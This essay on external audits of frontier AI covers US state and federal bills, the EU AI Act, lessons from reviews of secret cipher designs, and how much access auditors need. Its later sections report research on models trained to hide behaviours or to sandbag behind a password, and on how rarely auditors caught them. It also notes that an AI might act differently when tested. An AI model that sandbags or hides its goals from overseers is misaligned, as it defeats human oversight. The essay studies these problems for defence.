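The second law creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or carry out an audit of compliance with state law without registering. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have barred them from taking such a job for a year after the audit. That would have been a better safeguard, because an auditor can be lenient with a company and apply for a job there once the audit ends.

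Virginia has only ordered a study. Under HB 797, a legislative commission is to recommend how the state should license IVOs, and legislators could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on the Illinois and California bills.

The first Illinois audits are due the same year California's criteria for IVOs are supposed to be ready, and a year before the state's register has to open. So companies will probably have to choose their first auditors without an official list of competent ones.

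### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required the leading developers to be audited twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In July they introduced a shorter bill drawn from it (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

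The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925 in the U.S. House of Representatives, has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to two committees on 23 July. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September.

Under the bill, a company would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework if its AI work has cost at least $1 billion over three years and its revenue exceeded $50 million in that time. The terms are close to those in Illinois, except that the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and auditors would have a right to question staff and examine systems.

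A company with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years would also have to hire an IVO licensed by the department. The IVO would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, including for models it uses only internally, and would report at least every six months. If Larkfield kept to a framework that allowed a dangerous release, it would pass the compliance audit, but the IVO could still fail it.

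The IVO assesses whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. Suppose Heron has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people. The expected loss is one life a year. If doctors who use Heron save 50 extra lives a year, it passes on this simple count. Yet its risk is 10,000 times the illustrative limit in Buhl and colleagues' safety case. The bill doesn't specify how to weigh lives against profits, or benefits to customers against risks to everyone else, so two honest IVOs could easily disagree.

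The reporting rules are stronger than the terms METR has worked under. The IVO must send its report to the department and the company at the same time, so the company cannot edit it first. The company has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the IVO has seven more days to give its opinion of the response. The public gets a redacted version within 30 days. Officials can read the full report on request, and the department can review redactions that seem excessive.

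Under the bill, an IVO that concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Violating an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day. For less urgent problems, later regulations would set out when a company must follow the IVO's recommendations.

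IVOs would have a strong reason to be careful, because the department must revoke an IVO's licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out. But the bill protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This protection might persuade cautious firms to enter a new market, but it would also remove some of the pressure on them to be careful. The Transparency Coalition relies on that pressure when it cites the collapse of Enron's auditor as proof that a single fraud can destroy an audit firm.

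The bill's definition of a "frontier" model is another weakness. Like the definition in Illinois, it covers only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing power, so some dangerous models may fall below this threshold. The bill would let the department raise the threshold but not lower it.

The IVOs would not start soon either. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would have up to a year after the department licensed the first available IVO.

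### The European Union's AI Act and code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's briefing, groups parts of the act with the Californian and New York laws, which generally have developers assess and disclose their own risks.

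The European Commission can examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an API or to its source code. The developer does not choose the experts, so they are more like Gujarat's randomly assigned auditors than the auditors companies will hire in Illinois. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or withdraw a model. But it decides when to use these powers, and no model has to pass such an examination before release.

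The other way is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary means of complying with the act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for qualified evaluators and find none. They send the Commission a full report on each model and publish a summary only if doing so helps reduce the risk.

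The EU has delayed the act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as lifts, the date has moved from August 2027 to August 2028. One of the main reasons for the delay was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. The delay does not affect the duties of frontier developers.

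### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 contained four commitments and no dates. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the six companies agreed on deadlines, which the White House announced on 3 December. Stan lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
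- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Oddly, the auditors will arrive a month before the companies must have any standards for them to check, and the companies will write those standards themselves. Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline, and there is no date by which an audit must finish. Still, the pledge takes effect a year before the Illinois law, and it may show which audit firms can do the work and how much access companies will give them.

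The table compares the measures that set terms for outside checks.

| Measure and status | Who must have an outside check | What the assessor checks against | How often | What the public sees | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315: law, audits from 2028 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The act and the company's own framework | Yearly | Summary and redacted report | State can sue if the company broke the rules or its own framework |
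| California SB 813 and AB 1405: law, in force in stages to 2029 | Nobody | Methods that the auditor proposes, subject to state criteria | Not set | Register of auditors | These laws impose no penalty on the developer |
| FRONTIER Act: bill in the House | Large developers; the very largest also need an IVO | The company's framework; for IVOs, whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Yearly; IVOs report at least every six months | Summaries and redacted reports | Government can suspend a model if the risk is imminent |
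| EU AI Act and code: law in force, code voluntary | Developers that sign the code, with exceptions; the Commission can examine others | The act, the code and the company's framework | For each new model, unless an exception applies | Summary where it helps to reduce risk | Commission can fine the developer or restrict the model |
| White House accord: voluntary pledge | Six companies | Standards that each company writes | Not set | No deadline for publishing anything | Nothing specified |

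### Who supports mandatory audits?

The largest developers have accepted outside auditors in principle, at least on terms they helped to shape. Illinois lawmakers amended their AI accountability bill to meet concerns from Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI, Republican senators and the state's emergency agency. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, the changes clarified who could be an auditor and what an audit should cover, and added protection for company secrets. Lawmakers also moved the start from 2027 to 2028 and specified that private citizens could not sue under the act.

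Supporters of the FRONTIER Act stress that it would give companies one national standard. Co-sponsor Scott Franklin adds, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, that it would cover only a handful of companies and spare start-ups. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the IVO model, backs the bill and wants to keep refining it. Fathom takes no money from corporations, so it has no financial stake in the audit business, but it has an obvious interest in seeing its own idea succeed.

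Cost is a common objection to audits. In 2025 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that AI auditing was still developing and that audits were expensive, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the state agency expected an earlier version of the auditor register to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Audit costs matter more for small companies than for frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of an audit at their lowest assurance level at up to $600,000, which is about 0.12 per cent of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered in Illinois. The shortage of people who can audit well is probably a more serious problem than the price.

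Many people who want regulation object to overriding state law. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the Great American AI Act within hours of its release, and that labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

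The FRONTIER Act would override fewer state laws, but with no end date. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office names the Illinois act as one of the laws this provision targets. The federal checks would be tougher than those in Illinois, so replacing state rules with federal ones might be worthwhile if Congress passed the whole bill and the department enforced it. It would be a mistake if the licensing rules came late or the department did little with the reports, because states could no longer step in with their own requirements. Illinois, by contrast, will accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own if the federal audits are at least roughly as strict.

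The industry could also gain too much influence over its auditors. California's working groups on standards must include engineers from competing AI companies, who know the technology best but whose employers will be affected by the standards. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose among the licensed IVOs, and an IVO known for strict judgments might lose clients. The bill would require Congress's auditors to report every year on how independent the IVOs are, apparently because of this risk. In a letter of 16 September 2026, a coalition asked for binding standards set by government, which would make it harder for companies to choose a lenient test.

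### What can an auditor certify without a technical standard?

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Financial auditors have such standards, along with detailed accounting rules for judging, for example, whether a company has recorded a debt correctly. AI auditors can borrow the general rules about evidence, record-keeping and independence, but they have no equivalent of the accounting rules. The AI risk framework that NIST released in 2023 is voluntary, and ISO/IEC 42001 lets companies set their own limits.

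Writing the missing rules will be difficult. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes advantages of outside assessment, including fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise, but calls effective assessment an open technical and policy problem. According to the Center, a useful assessment needs tests that measure what the assessors intend, and these remain notoriously hard to build. Assessors also need some idea of how people will use or misuse the system, which is hard to predict, and agreement about which risks matter most, of which there is little. The Center adds that the regulations need careful design.

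An auditor in Illinois can still certify facts about the past, such as whether Larkfield reported every attempt on the simulated grid. But the auditor could not certify that a success rate of 1 in 100 is safe enough, because neither the Illinois act nor any accepted standard sets an acceptable rate.

California's law and the FRONTIER Act would have IVOs propose their own tests. There is a good argument for this, since a test written into a regulation could be out of date before it took effect. METR's hardest software tasks, for example, became too easy to find the limits of Claude Mythos 5. The FRONTIER Act would require each IVO to keep its methods current and would let the department revoke its licence if they became obsolete. The disadvantage of this approach is that certificates from different IVOs may mean quite different things.

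It would be better for the government to set the limit on harm and for assessors to choose the tests. How much risk of a catastrophe the public should bear is a political decision, and neither Larkfield nor a firm it pays is well placed to make it. Assessors can make the technical judgment of whether a given test shows that Heron stays below the limit, and can revise it as models change, provided they publish their methods so others can find the mistakes. Even with a clear legal limit, though, no test can measure the yearly chance of the rarest disasters when it is as low as one in ten million. In those cases an honest assessor would have to report that the evidence is insufficient, and the law would need to specify whether the company may release the model anyway.

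## How can a design be checked if it cannot be published?

Even assessors who publish their methods often can't publish the model, the safeguards or the test questions. The kind of review that is possible depends on why these things have to stay secret.

A trade secret is information that competitors could use, such as how Larkfield trained Heron. Larkfield can still show it to an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement, as companies do with their financial auditors. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that evaluators who work for several AI companies might accidentally carry know-how from one to another. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a company's own staff may be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly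 try to recruit one another's researchers.

Model weights need stronger protection, because no contract can undo a theft. Reviewers can test Heron without their own copy by working on Larkfield's servers, under controls that stop them from taking the weights.

Some things would help attackers or weapon makers if they leaked, such as a reliable way past Heron's filter, or access to a version of Heron that refuses nothing, which evaluators use to measure what the model could do without its safeguards. Only a few vetted people should have them.

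Outside assessors have to keep their test questions secret from the developer. If Larkfield saw the simulated power grid in advance, it could train Heron to do badly on it. The assessors can publish a test after using it, as long as they write a new one for the next model.

### DES

Cryptographers have decades of experience with partly secret designs. IBM developed the DES cipher around 1974, and the government published all of it but not the reasons for its design. The most puzzling parts were eight tables, called S-boxes, which each replace six bits with four. Many people suspected that a trap door was hidden in the numbers in these tables.

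Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, finally gave the reasons 17 years after DES became a standard. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains that IBM chose the tables to resist differential cryptanalysis, an attack that outsiders did not yet know. The attacker encrypts two messages that differ in a known way and follows the difference through the cipher. DES mixes in the key with an operation called XOR, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. When the same key *k* is mixed into two messages *a* and *b*, it cancels out of the difference:

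(*a* XOR *k*) XOR (*b* XOR *k*) = *a* XOR *b*

An attacker who can predict how the tables change this difference can work back to the key. IBM therefore required that no change in a table's input should produce the same change in its output more than a quarter of the time. A useful pattern has to hold for at least 12 rounds, and the designers made sure it would pass through an average of at least 1.6 tables per round, or about 19 in all. The chance that the pattern holds is then at most about (1/4)¹⁹, or one in 270 billion.

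IBM kept this quiet after talking to the NSA, because the attack worked against many other ciphers and disclosing it would have lost the United States an advantage. Coppersmith was defending his own work, but outsiders' results support him. When Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack and used it on DES, they needed about 160 trillion messages of their own choosing, encrypted with the victim's key.

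The real weakness of DES was its short key, which everyone could see. Kostyuk and Landau (2022) report in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* that an internal NSA history confirms the agency forced the adoption of a 56-bit key when IBM wanted 64 bits. So the NSA had weakened DES, but not through the tables, as many people suspected. Without the designers' reasons, outsiders could not tell whether the tables made the cipher stronger or weaker, and a sound decision about them reduced trust in the cipher for nearly two decades.

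### Skipjack

In April 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls and other sensitive communications. Two agencies would each hold part of every chip's key, so that the police could listen in when the law allowed it. The chip used an NSA cipher called Skipjack, which the government kept secret to protect the NSA's design techniques and to prevent anyone from building compatible devices without the police access. To reassure the public, the government let five outside experts study the cipher and report their findings.

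The five met for three days in June and three in July, and signed their report on 28 July. They were well qualified, but not all of them were detached. Walter Tuchman had helped to develop DES, and David Maher was working on an AT&T telephone device that used the chip. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) acknowledges that a full evaluation would have taken many person-years and was "not feasible", so the five mainly reviewed how the NSA had designed and tested Skipjack. The NSA told them that dozens of its analysts had tried to break the cipher, many for at least a year.

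They also ran some tests of their own, on an NSA supercomputer and with NSA staff helping to write the programs. They checked whether the output looked random, tried two keys that might have been weak, looked for symmetries and examined the cipher's resistance to differential cryptanalysis. They came to three conclusions:

- Nobody was likely to find a key by trying them all in the next 30 to 40 years. Skipjack's key had 80 bits, 24 more than that of DES. If computing became half as expensive every 18 months, searching for a Skipjack key would cost as much as searching for a DES key did in 1993 only after 24 × 1.5 = 36 years.
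- There was no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut.
- Skipjack would remain secure even if an attacker knew how it worked.

The government declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998, which allowed outsiders to check the panel's work. Biham, Alex Biryukov and three other researchers began at once, and the first note listed in *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) is from the next day. A week later they showed that a personal computer could break the cipher in seconds if just three of its 320 XOR operations were removed. They wrote in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) that Skipjack did not have "a large margin of safety".

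By 1999, Biham, Biryukov and Shamir had an attack on 31 of Skipjack's 32 rounds. It eliminated a trial key whenever decrypting with it produced a difference that could never occur with the correct key. Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005), in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, put the work at about 2⁷⁸ steps, slightly less than trying all 2⁸⁰ keys. The attack did not extend to the full cipher. Other researchers also published attacks on shortened versions, and in 2001 Louis Granboulan found that some of those didn't work. When a panel reviews a design in secret, nobody outside it can catch such errors.

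The panel was therefore right that Skipjack had no known shortcut, but readers of its report could not learn that the cipher was one round away from having one. When NIST chose AES, it measured this margin, the number of rounds left unbroken, for every finalist. The panel had looked at differential cryptanalysis and reported only that the technique would not break the full cipher. It might have said more if asked how many rounds an attacker could defeat.

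The panel left the key storage system to a later report. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that people could use Clipper's encryption while keeping the keys from the government, which defeated the purpose of the chip. The panel also did not win over the public. Kostyuk and Landau report that 318 of the 320 comments on the proposed standard opposed it, though many people objected to giving the government their keys no matter how good the cipher was.

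### Dual_EC_DRBG

The random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG was never secret, but the way it became a standard kept most experts from examining it early on. Computers use such generators to make encryption keys. Dual_EC_DRBG used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number *s* that changed at every step. It multiplied *Q* by *s* and output most of the result as its random number, then multiplied *P* by *s* to get the next value of *s*.

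Normally, nobody can work back from the output to *s*. But suppose the person who chose the points made *P* by multiplying *Q* by a number *a*, and kept *a*. That person could guess the few missing bits of the output to get *sQ*, then multiply by *a*. Since *a* × *sQ* = *sP*, the result gives them the generator's next secret number, and with it every later output.

The NSA supplied the generator's points. It first took the generator to the American standards body ANSI, where membership costs too much for most universities, and to ISO, which admits only national standards bodies. NIST relied on their work. In the NIST presentation *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, Kelsey recalls that someone raised the possible trap door in a committee meeting, but that it "didn't seem like a real threat". The obvious remedy was to replace the points with new ones that anyone could verify were random. But at least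 one company had already built a product with the NSA's points, so the committee kept them and allowed others to generate their own, which nobody did as far as NIST knows.

NIST approved the generator in 2006. Outside researchers found that its output was not quite random, and in 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson explained the possible back door at a major conference. The company Certicom had described how to exploit the back door in a patent application, which became public a month after the standard, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*. NIST did not tell people to stop using the generator until September 2013, after the New York Times reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The final version of the standard without the generator came out in June 2015, according to Project Bullrun.

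In this case outsiders found the flaw and the standards body did not act on it. Kostyuk and Landau note that NIST looked for evidence that anyone had corrupted the algorithm and found none, when it should have asked whether anyone could have. An auditor at Larkfield who finds no sign of a hidden trigger in Heron should also ask whether Larkfield's procedures would have stopped an employee from planting one.

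### How much access do AI auditors need?

Reviewers of Skipjack could at least read the complete design, but AI auditors often have only black-box access. Casper and colleagues place grey-box access between black-box and white-box access. It adds some internal information, such as the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. "Outside-the-box" access covers the code, training data, documents and results of internal tests.

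"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model and see its outputs. A model accepts so many possible inputs that black-box testers have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss rare failures. They also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors with white-box access, who can inspect the model's internal workings, can calculate which changes to an input will push the model towards a forbidden answer, which is usually faster than trial and error. They can also train the model a little more to see whether dangerous abilities that the developer suppressed come back.

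One of their examples is a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box tester can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't do this. An auditor with white-box access might find that nothing inside the model distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. That would be stronger evidence, because the model can't adjust its answers to a difference it doesn't register.

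*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should include at least black-box tests, because they show how the system behaves in use. The two positions are compatible. An auditor who studied only Heron's weights could miss a badly configured filter that every customer encounters.

Evaluators are also short of time. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that evaluators were still getting days instead of weeks. Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

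### Does deeper access help in practice?

Researchers can test auditors by hiding something in a model and seeing whether the auditors find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess them. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses. It identified the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time with an ordinary chat interface.

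Black-box tools worked best. The agent's success rate rose to 58 per cent when a second AI wrote many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but made little difference or lowered it on the others. One white-box tool, meant to make models more honest, cut the overall rate to 22.3 per cent. The agent often failed to use good evidence when a tool supplied it, so a skilled person might get better results with the same tools.

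People have found such work difficult too. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a game about sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a "red team" of three or four people prepared five models, and a "blue team" of the same size had to work out which ones were sandbagging. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the blue team.

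| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| What the blue team could do | Read transcripts, try prompts and look for signs of deception inside the models | Train the models on up to 16 correct examples |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the blue team missed one of the two sandbagging models and accused all three honest ones. It therefore judged one model in five correctly, while coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. Measurements of the models' internals correctly identified one sandbagger, but the odd habits also set off false alarms. In the second phase, training on a single correct example was enough to bring out the hidden ability in both sandbaggers. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so the team still could not reliably tell them apart.

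These results come from one team and very few models, so they cannot give a general success rate. The red team was also playing a dishonest developer, and models that learn to sandbag by accident may be easier to catch. Still, 240 hours were not enough for the blue team, and that is about the time five experts would spend in six eight-hour days of meetings, as the Skipjack panel did.

Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access is strongest for access that lets auditors train the model. Auditors who can train Heron can recover an ability it is hiding, even if they can't prove that the ability was hidden. For a safety decision, knowing about the ability may matter more than that proof. A company can let auditors train a model through an online interface without giving them the weights.

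### Secure rooms and graded access

The simplest way to protect weights is to bring the auditors to them. Casper and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and AI auditors could similarly work in a secure room at the company. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, including escorts, records of every file an auditor opens, and accounts that shut off automatically. Hosting auditors this way takes up the company's staff time. The auditors also have to rely on the company's computers, as the Skipjack panel relied on the NSA's.

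Auditors can do some of the work remotely. In one proposal that Casper and colleagues describe, the company gives them a mock model and mock data to develop their tests on, then runs the finished tests on the real model and data. But a remote interface can leak more than it appears to. Researchers have worked out details of a model's size and internal structure from the probabilities it gives to possible next words.

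The EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, reserving the most sensitive for the cases that need it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
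| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A new model that is significantly more capable |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

Choosing the level this way can fail because the developer may not know that a model is dangerous until somebody has examined it closely. A sandbagging model, for example, would appear to need only AL1.

### Hashed answers

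Publishing test questions about biological weapons with their answers is dangerous. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) suggests publishing the questions with a hash, or fingerprint, of each answer instead. Several experts write questions and answer one another's. An organiser compares the hashes of their answers and keeps the questions on which the experts agree, without ever seeing the answers. Anyone can then put the questions to a model, hash its answers and check them against the published hashes.

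The answers have to be exact, because changing one letter changes the whole hash. This rules out most questions about judgment or method. The answers also have to be hard to guess. Bricman recommends a slow hash that takes about a minute to compute on one processor core, so trying 10,000 chemicals would take a week. With 100 cores it would take less than two hours, and a language model could put the most likely chemicals first.

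Hashing does not keep the questions secret either. A developer could hire experts to answer them and train a model on those answers. A model could also conceal its capabilities by giving wrong answers.

### Sealed hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Larkfield may want to keep its model secret from an auditor, and the auditor may want to keep its test secret from Larkfield. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit run inside a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The company sends in its encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test. Only the overall score comes out, with a signature that ties it to that model and test. Customers can later check that the model answering them is the one that was tested, which would expose a company that swapped models after the audit.

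Running a small model, compressed to fit, on the prototype cost 21.7 times as much as running it on an ordinary AI chip, and it ran at about a hundredth of the speed. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer chips to reduce the cost multiple to about five. Everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware. One successful attack could expose both the weights and the test.

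A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need for trusted hardware. It convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which Larkfield would first send the auditor a commitment to Heron's weights. Like a sealed envelope, the commitment would prevent the auditor from reading the weights and Larkfield from changing them without being caught. The auditor would choose the test questions only after receiving the commitment. Larkfield would then run them and send back the score, with a proof that the committed weights had produced it.

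The order matters because Larkfield can't adjust Heron to questions it hasn't seen. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main calculations took 131 seconds to prove, and checking the proof took less than half a second. These timings are for individual operations, not a complete audit, and the checking time is for a passage of 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. A tester who spends forty hours trying to get Heron into the simulated grid would produce far more text than that.

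Even a perfect proof would establish only Heron's score on the test. Heron might have detected that it was being tested and deliberately performed below its ability, and Larkfield might sell customers a different model from the one tested. People would still have to judge whether the test supports the safety claim.

### What can a small panel do?

A few vetted experts can make that judgment on the public's behalf. They can read the full design, compare it with what the developer has announced, question the staff and try the known attacks. Like the Skipjack panel, they can also say whether a safeguard would still work if its design leaked, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires.

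A small panel of reviewers can't replace a large number of attackers. If each reviewer has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a flaw, at least one of fifty reviewers will almost certainly find it, but there is a 59 per cent chance that a panel of five will miss it. To do as well as the fifty, each of the five would need a 65 per cent chance of finding it. Well-chosen experts might manage that for familiar kinds of flaw, but probably not for a kind that nobody has thought of yet. A panel also can't give everyone else the means to repeat its work.

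A panel could still publish much more than a verdict. It could state who chose its members, which tests it ran and on whose computers, what it had no time to test, and how close each attack came to succeeding. If the 1993 review of Skipjack had reported how close each attack came, the public would have learned then what it learned about the cipher in 1998. Members who disagree should be able to say so in the report, and the developer should have to answer their objections in writing. Critics of Dual_EC_DRBG could not make NIST do this.

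Secrecy can also have an end date. Once no model in use depends on an old filter, Larkfield could publish its design along with the panel's full report, and outsiders could see what the panel had missed. That would come too late to protect the filter's users, but it would show how far to trust the same reviewers next time. Instructions for making a weapon don't go out of date, so that part of the record would have to stay secret.

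## What can review achieve when there is no time for years of it?

NIST took almost five years to choose AES and publish it as a standard, and nearly eight years to go from calling for post-quantum designs to publishing the first three standards. Frontier AI models come out weeks apart. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. METR spent about seven weeks reviewing one section of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

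More reviewers can do the same work in less time, so the strength of the evidence depends on how much total effort people put into attacking a design. But a review that lasts only a few weeks usually involves little effort.

### What survival is worth

Suppose attackers break a design at a constant rate *λ* per unit of effort, where a unit might be one year's work by everyone who attacks designs of that kind. The chance that the design survives effort *t* is then e^(−*λt*). Nobody knows *λ*. If every rate was equally likely beforehand, surviving effort *t* makes the high rates less plausible, and averaging over all the rates gives a simple result:

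chance of surviving further effort *s* = ∫ *t* e^(−*λt*) e^(−*λs*) d*λ* = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

A design that has survived 5 years therefore has a chance of 5/(5 + 5), or 1/2, of surviving 5 more. SIKE was broken after almost five years in public, so even odds don't seem too pessimistic. After only 0.1 years, or about five weeks, the chance of surviving 5 more years is 0.1/5.1, or about 2 per cent.

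These figures depend heavily on the assumption about *λ*. Break rates have no upper limit, so treating all rates as equally likely means assuming that a new design will almost certainly break quickly. The table shows how two milder assumptions change the chance of surviving 5 more units.

| Assumption before the review | After 0.1 units of review | After 5 units of review |
|---|---|---|
| Every break rate is equally likely | 2% | 50% |
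| Every break rate was equally likely, but the design has already survived one unit of attacks by its own makers | 18% | 55% |
| Half of all designs cannot be broken, and the other half have survived one unit of attacks by their makers | 61% | 94% |

A longer review always helps, but how much a short one should reassure anyone depends mostly on how often designs of that kind turn out to be sound. Cryptographers have a rough idea of that rate because they broke nearly half of the post-quantum entries, but nobody has a comparable record for the safety of frontier models.

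AI can help reviewers do more each week, but attackers can use it too. Suppose AI makes everyone ten times as productive. Reviewers could then complete 5 units in six months instead of five years. Over the next five years, attackers would put in 50 units, and the design's chance of surviving them would be 5/55, or 9 per cent. To restore even odds, reviewers would have to put in 50 units before release, which would again take five years.

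Faster tools make a design safer only if people use them to do more work before its release. Developers have one advantage, because they can attack a design with models that nobody else has yet.

### The vaccine review of 2020

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was able to review the first COVID-19 vaccine in three weeks partly because it had set the criteria beforehand. In June 2020, before the large trials began, it announced that a vaccine should prevent at least 50 per cent of cases, with a confidence interval that stayed above 30 per cent. On 6 October it added that researchers should have followed at least half of the participants for two months after their last dose. This ruled out an authorisation before the presidential election, and the White House had held up the new rule for about two weeks.

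Pfizer and BioNTech applied on 20 November. The FDA's staff analysed the trial data themselves, and on 8 December the agency published its analysis along with the companies' own. Two days later, its outside advisers questioned both in a meeting that anyone could watch online. They voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks for people aged 16 and over. The FDA authorised emergency use the next day.

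The main result was easy to interpret. About 43,000 people had been injected, half with the vaccine and half with a placebo. From a week after the second dose, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group fell ill with COVID-19, so the vaccine prevented about 95 per cent of cases (1 − 8/162).

No review of that trial could have ruled out rare side effects. Even if none of the roughly 21,700 people who got the vaccine had a particular reaction, the true rate could have been as high as about 1 in 7,000. Doctors recognised a rare heart inflammation, mostly in boys and young men, only after millions of people had been vaccinated, and the FDA added a warning in June 2021. Waiting for that information would have been a bad decision, because COVID-19 was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day.

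An AI regulator could copy the advance criteria, the published analyses and the public questioning, but it would have more trouble copying the trial. The FDA could count cases of an illness that doctors know how to diagnose, while there is no agreed way to count near misses with an AI that might escape control. An AI, unlike a vaccine, might also behave differently when it is in a trial. And the FDA could have stopped the vaccinations if something had gone badly wrong, whereas Larkfield could not recall Heron if it were stolen.

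### Two weeks with a new attack

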